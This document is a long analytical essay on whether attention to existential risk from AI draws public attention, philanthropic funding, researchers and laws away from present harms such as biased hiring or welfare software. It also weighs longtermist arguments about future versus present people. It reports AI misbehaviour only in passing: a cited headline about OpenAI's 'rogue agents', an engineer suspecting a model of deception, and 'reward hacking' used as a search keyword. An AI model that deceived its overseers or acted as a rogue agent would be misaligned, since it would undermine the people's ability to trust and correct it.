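Participants then rated possible outcomes on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause the problem or be able to cause it. "Likelihood" was the chance of it happening within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it did. The table gives the estimated effect of the existential headlines on ratings of immediate risks.

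| Measure | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

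A P-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could expect three or four to pass that test by luck even if none were true. They therefore adjusted the P-values upwards.

Distraction would produce negative effects, but six of the seven estimated effects are positive. The exception, a fall in perceived impact in May, narrowly missed statistical significance. The June estimate for the same measure was slightly positive. However, everyone in the June experiment was American, so it cannot rule out that the Britons who took part in May reacted differently.

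The headlines did affect participants in other ways. On the five-point scale, those who read about existential risks rated AI's capability to cause such disasters 0.28 higher in February and 0.25 higher in June. Participants still considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd given that existential risks include human extinction. A ten-point scale may partly explain this, since someone who gives mass unemployment a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher.

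The study found no clear effect, but a slight fall in concern remains possible. Working back from the June P-value for impact gives a plausible range of about −0.2 to +0.4 on the ten-point scale, which makes a large fall unlikely. The online essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far when it concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes was more careful, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

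### What the experiments could not test

Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly without having to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks, but based their conclusion on the separate ratings. In the research on moral circles, by contrast, greater concern for future people meant less for others when participants had only a limited amount to give.

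The researchers also chose what everyone read. Outside an experiment, editors make that choice, and the distraction argument is partly that they don't commission reports on present harms, such as wrongful arrests, so readers never learn of them. Months of repeated warnings might also have effects that five headlines do not. Legislators differ from members of the public because they have limited time for hearings and hear from lobbyists as well as journalists.

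Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give a different reason to doubt that talk of extinction holds public attention. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't connect such warnings to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the messages are about lost jobs, unstable relationships or mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy, so they have a practical interest in which messages work.

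If they are right, talk of extinction is a poor way to keep the public engaged. But the harms that worked better in their research could happen to almost anyone. An office worker may find it much easier to imagine losing her job to AI than being wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, especially if the software rarely misidentifies people who look like her. The public can therefore focus on present harms and still overlook the people who suffer most from them.

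### Searches, followers and front pages

A 2023 analysis by Grunewald was an early attempt to measure attention outside an experiment. It looked at five areas after that spring's wave of warnings: new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants to organisations working on present harms, and the comparison with environmentalism.

Policies and grants showed little sign of neglecting present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The British government's AI safety summit fits the distraction argument better, because three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk.

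Grunewald also compared searches for 14 critics, organisations and present harms before and after the warnings, and interest rose for 11 of them. He then used a statistical model to try to separate the effect of existential risk from general interest in AI. More searches about existential risk were associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer about copyright, but most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Grunewald had to assume that no hidden factor influenced both kinds of search, which he admits is unrealistic.

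Critics gained Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings, with sudden jumps for Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. They may well have attracted these followers by arguing against the warnings, so the new followers could have been interested in the dispute and learned little about welfare software or wrongful arrests.

The comparison with environmentalism is the least conclusive of the five strands of evidence. Campaigns about climate change did not stop rich countries from reducing air pollution, but nobody knows whether they would have reduced it faster if climate change had received less attention. Grunewald called each strand weak and claimed only that together they give some reason to doubt the distraction argument.

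Swoboda and colleagues conclude more firmly that claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", but they rely partly on Grunewald, so the two findings are not independent. Their co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Grunewald works on AI governance and has declared a position closer to those who worry about existential risk. These interests do not refute their arguments, just as the TESCREAL label does not refute a forecast of extinction, but they are a good reason for someone else to repeat the work.

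Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction may occur. For instance, people who worry about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while some who worry about extinction may think this does nothing to prevent it. Much of Swoboda and colleagues' case is that critics have not proved their claims, which does not show that attention to present harms has held up.

Grunewald's data end in 2023, so they do not cover the period after Coxon resigned in September 2026. His post would make a good test because it reached tens of millions of people and has an exact date. Researchers could count news reports on AI discrimination in the weeks before and after it, but they would have to decide what counts as a loss of attention. Suppose newspapers published 100 articles a week about AI before the post, including 20 about discrimination, and 300 a week afterwards, including 30 about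 discrimination. Coverage of discrimination would have risen by half, but its share of AI coverage would have fallen from 20 to 10 per cent. Critics of extinction talk could cite the smaller share as evidence of lost attention, while their opponents could point to the increase in articles. To find out who was right, a researcher would need to estimate how many articles about discrimination the newspapers would have published if Coxon had not resigned.

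## Does work on existential risk take money, researchers and laws from present harms?

Money, research and laws are better documented than attention. Foundations publish many of their grants, papers list their authors, and laws are dated. These records can show whether work on present harms shrank while work on existential risk grew, but showing that one change caused the other requires further evidence.

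### What displacement would look like

Suppose a foundation spends £10 million a year on AI, with £6 million for lawyers who help people harmed by software and £4 million for research on controlling advanced systems. The next year it swaps the two amounts. This is a clear case of displacement, because the same trustees divided a fixed budget and gave the researchers £2 million that had gone to the lawyers. The research would not have displaced legal help if the lawyers had lost the money because the foundation's investments fell in value, or if a different donor who would never have hired lawyers had paid for the research.

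Now suppose the budget doubles to £20 million, and the trustees give the lawyers £8 million and the researchers £12 million. Both groups receive more than before, but the lawyers' share has fallen from 60 to 40 per cent. Under the old split they would have received £12 million, and the £4 million difference is an opportunity cost of the research. The distraction argument can refer to a fall in funding, as in the first case, or to a missed gain, as in this one. Accounts can show a fall, but identifying a missed gain requires a judgement about what the trustees would otherwise have done.

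### Who pays for which work

Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is the largest funder of AI safety, the field that includes most work on existential risk from AI. Most of its money comes from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million it committed in August.

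The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, updated on 1 November) from Manifund, itself a funding platform, gives estimates for the whole field. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it includes a second fund for catastrophic risks.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
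| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| Six smaller funders | about 32 | about 93 |

The columns add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because some funders give through others. Several of the 2026 figures are guesses. The OpenAI Foundation has not published a list of its grants in this area, and Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. Some of the money goes to subjects other than extinction, such as AI's effects on young people. Even so, spending has probably grown about threefold in a year.

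The largest recent pledge for work on AI's effects on people today is much smaller. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced that a coalition of ten foundations, including Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, will spend $500 million over five years. The money averages $100 million a year and also has to cover education and the arts. The coalition's first joint grants, listed in Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, included $500,000 for DAIR, Gebru's research institute. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant was 320 times as much, at $160 million, and went to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution.

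These figures leave out a good deal of work on present harms. A legal aid office that defends a family against a welfare agency's software may not describe that as AI work, and each of the ten foundations also makes its own grants. But the gap is too wide for any plausible correction to close.

A wide funding gap does not show that existential risk work takes money from work on present harms. None of the ten foundations in Humanity AI appears in Manifund's table, so the two kinds of work mostly have different donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* had already noted that foundations sceptical of AI tend to have no ties to the technology industry, and that Gebru and Buolamwini had received sizable grants. There is also no sign that these donors are withdrawing. Humanity AI followed an earlier joint initiative, described in Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies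 Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, that paid for efforts to hold AI companies accountable for racial, social and economic bias. These pledges point towards growth, but they don't show yearly spending, so they can't rule out a fall in funding for some kinds of work.

Direct competition for money is most likely within the OpenAI Foundation. According to Manifund, it has programmes for AI resilience, civil society and curing diseases, and is developing another on AI's economic effects. If its budget stopped growing, its staff would have to take money from one programme to expand another.

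Public spending is harder to divide between existential risk and present harms. Manifund mentions the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million run by the UK's AI Security Institute, but only part of that is public money because its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. That work could help a rejected job applicant as well as an engineer who suspects a model of deception. Neither programme is evidence that a government cut spending on present harms to pay for it. There is too little evidence on public money to support a conclusion either way.

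### Where the money would otherwise have gone

Coefficient Giving's main alternative to AI safety seems to be global health. On 23 July 2026, its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that Coefficient would give $1 billion that year to programmes recommended by GiveWell, which looks for charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Seven months earlier, Coefficient had planned to give $175 million. The money pays for projects such as vaccinating children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and giving antibiotics to infants in Burkina Faso.

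Others who compare these causes also see global health as the competing cause. In *Eric Dalva's Quick Takes*, Dalva called the increase a bad decision because he expected donations to do more good over ten years in areas such as AI, biosecurity and American democracy. A reply on the same forum page quoted Moskovitz as saying budgets were rising "across all categories".

If money for AI safety displaced spending on global health, it would take resources from some of the poorest people in the world without taking any from projects on AI's present harms. Infants in Burkina Faso, for example, are a marginalised group because of their poverty, even though they are not victims of biased software.

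Work on existential risk didn't take money from present harms in 2026, because total funding grew. Coefficient Giving had announced earlier that Good Ventures' assets had risen by roughly 50 per cent since the end of 2023. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reported that GiveWell had committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026.

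Coefficient Giving's standard for accepting global health projects is better evidence than the totals. Coefficient has relaxed that standard, so a project now qualifies if it saves a year of healthy life for $100, where the previous limit was $50. If AI safety had been taking money from the health budget, the standard should have risen, because a funder with less money has to turn down projects it would once have accepted.

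However, the change only returned the standard to its 2022–23 level. In between, health projects had to meet a higher standard while Coefficient's spending on AI safety was growing. Even then, AI did not receive all the new money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that total giving rose by more than 50 per cent in 2025, and Manifund puts that year's total at over $1 billion. Together these figures imply an increase of at least $330 million, of which technical AI safety, security and field-building account for $183 million.

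The prospect of transformative AI gave Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures a reason to spend more on health now. They expect that AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that it needs less health aid later. The sooner they expect this to happen, the more sense it makes to spend the health budget today. They call this a secondary reason, after the growth in expected funding.

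The two causes also share money through investments. According to Manifund, Coefficient announced in October 2026 that when it invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, it will by default donate its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. This keeps Coefficient from having a financial interest in those companies while it works on AI policy. The charity reports that Coefficient expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

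The $160 million for Resolution still has an opportunity cost. It is about 25 times the cost of the antibiotic project in Burkina Faso, and Coefficient could have spent it on more projects of that kind. Whether it should have is a question of which work should take priority.

There is much less evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to work on AI's present harms in rich countries. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, does not fund more domestic work in the United States because he considers it comparatively well served already. Coefficient does fund some work relevant to both debates. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call for projects on how advances in AI will affect health and well-being, especially in low- and middle-income countries.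 The call is worth between $10 million and $30 million, at most 3 per cent of what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety that year.

Growth in funding may not last. Coefficient calls its $1 billion for GiveWell a one-off surge and warns that its expected future funding depends on extremely volatile assets. Much of the expected money would come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, according to TNW. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have combined philanthropic assets of about $370 billion, by one projection. Paying out a tenth of that each year would add about $37 billion to American giving, provided both companies list on the stock market. If AI shares fell sharply, funders who had promised money to both causes might have to cut one to protect the other, and displacement would become much more likely.

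On the evidence so far, work on existential risk has not reduced funding for work on present harms. The evidence is fairly strong for Coefficient's spending in 2026 and weaker for other donors, whose figures are less complete. The case for an opportunity cost is stronger, but most of that cost seems to fall on global health.

### Two fields that seldom work together

It is harder to increase the number of researchers than the amount of funding. Coefficient Giving writes that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages the organisations it funds to offer higher salaries to compete for talent. If those organisations recruited people who study discrimination, they could weaken that field even while its funding grew.

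Critics have made a similar complaint about biosecurity. Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* quotes a claim that by "flooding" the field with money, Coefficient absorbs much of the field's experienced research capacity and directs it towards extremely unlikely disasters. The quotation includes no figures, but it describes how one subject can lose research capacity to another without any cut in its budget.

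*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how the two fields relate. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve computer science conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that contained at least one of 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety or "algorithmic bias" for ethics. A language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

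Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They found that 83.1 per cent of the co-authorship links were between people in the same field. If people in two groups of about this size chose co-authors at random, only about half the links would fall inside a group.

The split between safety and ethics researchers may be less complete than the 83.1 per cent figure suggests. Of the 4,564 authors on the map, 2,328, or 51 per cent, count as mixed because their papers contained keywords from both fields. The 83.1 per cent matches what a count of only two groups would give, which suggests that the calculation left out links to mixed authors or assigned those authors to one side. Keywords also don't always show what a researcher cares about. "Interpretability" counts as a safety keyword and "transparency" as an ethics one,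 though both can refer to finding out why a system made a decision.

Roytburg and Miller also looked for bridging authors, whose co-written papers connect safety researchers to ethics researchers. If Ben has written one paper with Ana, who works on safety, and another with Chloe, who works on ethics, he lies on the shortest path between them. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields, and the best-connected 5 per cent lay on 88.1 per cent. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people.

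Roytburg and Miller's own comparison weakens that conclusion. When they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" on the same map, the top 1 per cent of authors still lay on 52.9 per cent of the paths. Prolific authors connect most people in this network, whatever those people study. They also report that the share of paths running through the original top 1 per cent fell to zero once they removed the 100 best-connected authors. But the top 1 per cent is only about 46 of the 4,564 authors, so removing 100 removed all of them, and the shuffled maps also gave zero.

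Safety and ethics researchers are also further apart, measured by the distance between authors, than chance would make them. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher could reach each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random. But by this measure ethics researchers are even less connected to one another than to safety researchers, since only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics could reach each other in five steps.

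All of this concerns how separate the two fields are, not whether one takes resources from the other. Dentists and heart surgeons rarely write papers together, but that doesn't suggest heart surgery reduces the supply of dentists. Displacement could even make two fields look more united. If safety organisations hired many researchers away from studying bias, those researchers would start writing papers with their new colleagues, which would increase the links between the fields while fewer people studied bias.

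To detect displacement, someone would have to follow individual researchers over time and look for signs such as people who moved from ethics to safety without being replaced, or doctoral students who wanted to study discrimination but could find funding only for alignment. Roytburg and Miller did not test for either. The nearly equal numbers of ethics and safety papers suggest that ethics has not disappeared from the conferences, but those numbers depend on which conferences they chose. Two that specialise in ethics and fairness supplied 1,349 of the papers. The study also leaves out company reports and work that had not passed peer review, where a good deal of safety research appears.

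Some of the new safety researchers come from outside research on present harms. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, and it also wants employees of AI companies to leave and start their own projects. These people would probably not otherwise have studied present harms, such as those caused by welfare software. There is good evidence that the two research fields are separate, but hardly any on whether one takes people from the other.

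### Three changes in the law

Legislators can pass two laws in the same year, but they have limited time, and companies lobby them to pass fewer. In the European Union, California and the United Kingdom, rules or institutions for the most advanced AI have changed at about the same time as protections against present harms. The timing sometimes fits the distraction argument, but testing that argument also requires looking at the reasons for each change.

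The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for organisations that use AI for high-risk purposes, such as hiring or deciding who receives benefits. The makers of the most powerful models must assess dangers that include loss of control. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start that same month, but the EU postponed them to December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules to August 2028. Job applicants will therefore wait at least 16 months longer for this protection against biased hiring software.

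The 2024 law had already set the enforcement date for the rules on general-purpose models, so nobody brought them forward to displace the delayed rules. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said the technical standards companies needed were late, and presented the change as part of a wider effort to simplify regulation and make European companies more competitive. In July 2025, companies including Airbus and ASML had asked for a two-year pause covering both sets of rules. Industry pressure and competitiveness therefore explain the delay better than fear of extinction does. That fear may have helped the rules on general-purpose models survive the same pressure, but this would not mean it weakened the delayed rules.

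In September 2026 California enacted bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and banned employers from firing workers based solely on an AI system's decision. Its legislators evidently did not have to choose between the two subjects.

Earlier years show that one such pair of laws proves little. In 2024, as Swoboda and colleagues describe, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said it could burden the state's companies and hold back innovation, and that it overlooked smaller models that might be just as dangerous. In 2025 he did the reverse, signing a law on frontier AI and vetoing a bill to restrict the use of automated systems to discipline and fire workers. He objected to the workplace bill mainly because he thought its requirements for businesses were too broad, much as he had objected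 to the catastrophic-risk bill the year before, so the 2025 decisions alone are weak evidence that existential risk had pushed workers aside.

Over the three years, the cost to business explains the vetoes better than competition between existential risk and present harms does. This is moderate evidence against one concern displacing the other when a governor signs or rejects a bill. Competition could still occur earlier, when legislators decide which bills to write and which witnesses to hear.

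The British case fits the distraction argument best, because a single public body dropped one present harm while continuing to work on catastrophic risks. When the government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it wanted the institute to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse.

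The government gave national security and economic growth as its reasons. It did not claim that extinction was more urgent than discrimination, and fraud and child abuse are present harms too. Three days before the announcement, at an international AI summit in Paris, Britain and the United States had refused to sign a declaration on inclusive AI. Britain complained that the declaration did not deal adequately with national security. Gebru's complaint that rivalry between states draws attention away from discrimination describes this change better than the usual charge that fear of extinction does so.

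The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because a government can treat loss of control over AI as a security threat, and the renamed institute still studies it. Officials who had spent two years hearing about catastrophe may have found it easier to see bias as a lesser problem. To show that this influenced them, a researcher would need internal documents or a record of staff and money moving from work on bias to work on catastrophic risks. The public announcement shows that the government dropped bias from the institute's remit, but it is only weak evidence that fear of extinction was the cause.

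## How much should future people count against disadvantaged people alive now?

Coefficient could have spent the $160 million it granted for alignment research on more health projects like the one for infants in Burkina Faso. Strong longtermists defend such grants with a calculation based on how many people could live after the present generation.

### The arithmetic

The best-known version of the sum comes from Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. In a passage that Thorstad quotes in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Bostrom ignores space settlement and digital minds, and still values the loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10¹⁶ human lives, or 10,000 trillion. Suppose a project lowers the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸, or one chance in 100 million. Then:

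10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

The project will almost certainly make no difference, yet on this reckoning it is worth as much as saving 100 million people.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, compare spending to benefit future people with spending on insecticide-treated bednets, which save about one life from malaria for every $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the good money can do in the near future. They use three estimates of how many people are still to come. For the lowest, 10¹⁴, they assume 10 billion lives a century for a million years, based on how long other mammal species last. The two higher estimates depend on small chances that people settle other planets or create conscious machines, which Greaves and MacAskill include in the count.

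| Lives gained per $100 | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

For AI, they assume that the chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the coming century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, or by one in a trillion for each $100. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, each $100 would save an expected 100 lives.

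On the lowest estimate, only AI safety work beats the nets, by a factor of 4,000. But the AI figures have the weakest support. Surveys of experts suggest that a 0.1 per cent risk is a cautious estimate, but the claim that $1 billion would prevent one catastrophe in 100 is Greaves and MacAskill's own judgement. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists, and that their case depends on how neglected the work is. In 2021 the only major foundation focused on it was spending under $30 million a year. Manifund's figures suggest that funders will spend about $1.85 billion on AI safety in 2026, so an extra $100 probably achieves less now than it did in 2021.

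To get from these numbers to an overriding priority for the future, a strong longtermist needs several assumptions:

1. A vast number of people could live in the future, and their lives would on average be good.
2. People today can change the risk, and the effect will last.
3. Adding a good life to the world is about as valuable as saving one.
4. A life counts equally whenever someone lives it.
5. The value of an option is the sum of everyone's benefits, each multiplied by its probability.
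6. When enough is at stake, people ought to do whatever is best, or close to it.

The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict, but extinction is permanent, and a dictatorship that used AI to hold power might be nearly permanent. The standard case for longtermism concerns a small set of risks and choices, as Greaves and Tarsney (2023) note in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, so it covers fewer decisions than its conclusion suggests.

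### People who may never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction would be terrible for the 8 billion people alive today, but people who would have been born later would never exist to be harmed by it. Excluding them reduces the 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's calculation to 8 billion, so the same cut in risk saves 80 expected lives instead of 100 million. Saving 80 lives may well justify the spending, but it doesn't take priority over every other use of the money.

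The main difficulty for this view is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. If a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large policies change where people work and whom they meet, so after a century or two hardly anyone alive would have been born under a different policy. Suppose a government lets companies bury toxic waste cheaply, and the waste leaks in 2150. The people who fall ill from it at 40 would never have existed if the government had refused. If their lives are worth living, the policy was not worse for them, and on a strict person-affecting view it was not worse for anyone.

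Most people find that absurd. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, draws on a reply by the philosopher Rahul Kumar, who holds that a duty to someone does not depend on which particular person she turns out to be. A builder owes safe stairs to whoever will live in the house, and the government likewise owes consideration to whoever will live near the waste. This gives the people who fall ill a complaint, but it gives none to people who are never born, because they never live near the waste or anywhere else. Someone can therefore condemn the policy and still deny that extinction wrongs people who are never born.

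Southan (2022) explains in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'* that Greaves and MacAskill think the longtermist argument can instead rest on improving life for the large population that may exist anyway, for instance by preventing a permanent dictatorship. Mogensen, in *Staking our future*, replies that the non-identity problem arises here too. He sees plausible grounds for denying that any sound argument leads from the fact that such improvements would be good to a duty to make them.

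Longtermists can also abandon person-affecting views and count total well-being, but then they face what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Anyone who cares about poverty has good reason to resist this conclusion. Person-affecting views therefore defeat the claim that preventing extinction has overriding priority. With Kumar's amendment, they still leave a substantial duty not to poison or subjugate the people who will live.

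### Does a later date make a life count for less?

A funder could keep future people from outweighing people alive now by giving benefits less weight the later they come. Economists call this pure time discounting when the weight falls because of the date alone, not because of uncertainty or the recipients' wealth. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, considers a rate of only 0.01 per cent a year, at which a benefit today counts more than 10⁴³ times as much as the same benefit in a million years.

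But that rate barely discounts lives in the next few centuries. With 10 billion lives a century, the whole future would still count for about a trillion lives, and on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions spending on AI would do 40 times as much good as the same spending on bednets. Bednets do more good only once the rate reaches roughly half a per cent a year. At that rate, one death today counts for as much as about 150 deaths in a thousand years' time.

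Few philosophers accept that people matter less simply because they live later. Riedener imagines that the whole universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years and then carry on, without anyone noticing. A woman has bought her partner a present for his birthday tomorrow. The freeze delays the birthday by a thousand years, but she had just as much reason to buy the present. If so, time itself doesn't matter, and anyone who wants to put present people first must appeal to something that usually goes with being alive now, such as a personal tie or a greater need.

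### Priority for the worst off

If people in 2300 are much richer than people today, prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse off, have a reason to protect a poor child from malaria before protecting those future lives. But even on the lowest estimate of the future population, they should favour malaria nets only if they count the child's life more than 4,000 times as much as a prosperous future person's. Greaves and MacAskill say that their argument still holds when the worse off get priority, which is true with ordinary weights.

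Giving absolute priority to the worst-off person would change the result, because no number of benefits to better-off people could outweigh a benefit to her. However, it would require a hospital to spend its whole budget on its sickest patient, even if that helped her only slightly. Extinction raises a further problem for prioritarians, since it is unclear how badly off a person is if she never lives.

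Future people may not be better off. MacAskill is optimistic because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) accept this but reply that harm is much easier to do than good. Any driver could kill or injure a crowd today but could not save as many people. They add that inventors have made weapons of mass destruction but nothing that does comparable good. Vaccines are a counterexample, but Persson and Savulescu need only the weaker point that selfishness and accidents can ruin the future without anyone wanting to. MacAskill also concedes that the worst suffering is more intense than the greatest pleasure.

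If they are right, the worst-off people may live in the future, and prioritarians should give those people extra weight. But longtermists would then be less confident that survival is good. Persson and Savulescu think that if certain catastrophes lay ahead, it would be better for all human life to end painlessly first. Someone who shares their doubts but still wants to help future people would try to improve the future before trying to prolong it. Such doubts change which future people should come first, but they do little to restore priority to the infants in Burkina Faso.

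### One grave complaint against many tiny chances

Suppose a doctor can either save one patient's life or cure a billion mild headaches. Many people think she should save the patient, however many headaches there are, because nobody with a headache has a complaint nearly as serious as the patient's. On this view, we should compare complaints one person at a time, not add up many small ones. Emma Curran discusses this subject in her 2025 paper "Longtermism and aggregation". Floris cites it as one of the few recent studies of longtermism from outside consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results.

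In Bostrom's calculation, the project raises each future person's chance of living by one in 100 million. A child who will die without treatment has a much stronger complaint than any of them, so someone who refuses to add up weak complaints will treat the child. Riedener shares part of this intuition. He begins with a septillion (10²⁴) future people and observes that his argument would sound no more convincing with a thousand times as many. If critics merely gave present people extra weight, they would change their minds once the number was large enough. He concludes that present people should sometimes, though not always, take priority regardless of the numbers.

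This objection is powerful, but it can also count against policies that are worth adopting. A safety rule that lowered each of a billion people's risk of death by one in a million would save about 1,000 lives, even though nobody would seem to have a serious complaint in advance if they were denied it. A government that rejected the rule to save one identified patient would have made a bad choice. Bednets raise the same difficulty, because donors do not know which child a net will save.

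Defenders can answer by counting complaints after the event, because each of the 1,000 people who would have died loses as much as the patient. But longtermists can say the same of everyone who would die, or never live, if their project failed. The cases still differ because the safety rule will almost certainly save many people and Bostrom's project almost certainly won't save anyone.

Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a tiny chance of a huge benefit decide everything. According to *Paper summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greaves and MacAskill reply to the charge of fanaticism by arguing that rejecting such gambles also has implausible consequences and that the probabilities may not be so small. They estimate that spending $1 billion would have a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. They admit, though, that their argument may depend on how they treat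 very small probabilities.

Anyone who refuses to add up many people's weak complaints can deny that the future has overriding priority, however large that future is. This objection is much weaker against a project that would greatly reduce a risk as high as Hubinger's 10 per cent, because each living person then has a great deal at stake.

### Caring more about people close at hand

Most people accept that a mother may rescue her own child before a stranger's. Riedener concludes that ties like hers are not enough to justify putting the present generation first, because people owe a good deal even to strangers, and a chance to help a quadrillion of them would outweigh almost anything. He therefore looks for reasons to care less about people in the distant future than about strangers alive today, and proposes two.

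Riedener's first argument is about authenticity. He imagines Leah, who teaches Zen but finds meditation tedious and doesn't really understand the philosophy. Something is wrong with building her life around a value she cannot appreciate. Someone who works for people a million years from now is in a similar position, because those people's friendships, art and pleasures may be unlike anything she can imagine. By contrast, a donor to the charity Oxfam doesn't know exactly whom she will help, but she knows roughly what makes their lives good.

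The second is meaning. In another of Riedener's examples, Egan donates sperm, and a woman named Djamila raises the resulting child with great care. The daughter's happy life adds more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, because so much of it reflects Djamila's character and effort. A funder of AI safety has even less influence on how people live in the distant future than Egan has on how the daughter lives.

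One objection is that both reasons concern the donor's life, not the needs of the people she could help. Riedener replies with the case of Kaya, an Eritrean politician who improves her country's schools. She could do slightly more good by working as a consultant and donating her earnings to improve Chinese factory farms, but she acts out of commitment to her fellow citizens, not to make her own life meaningful. This shows that Kaya isn't selfish, but it doesn't show that Eritrean schoolchildren have a stronger claim to her help.

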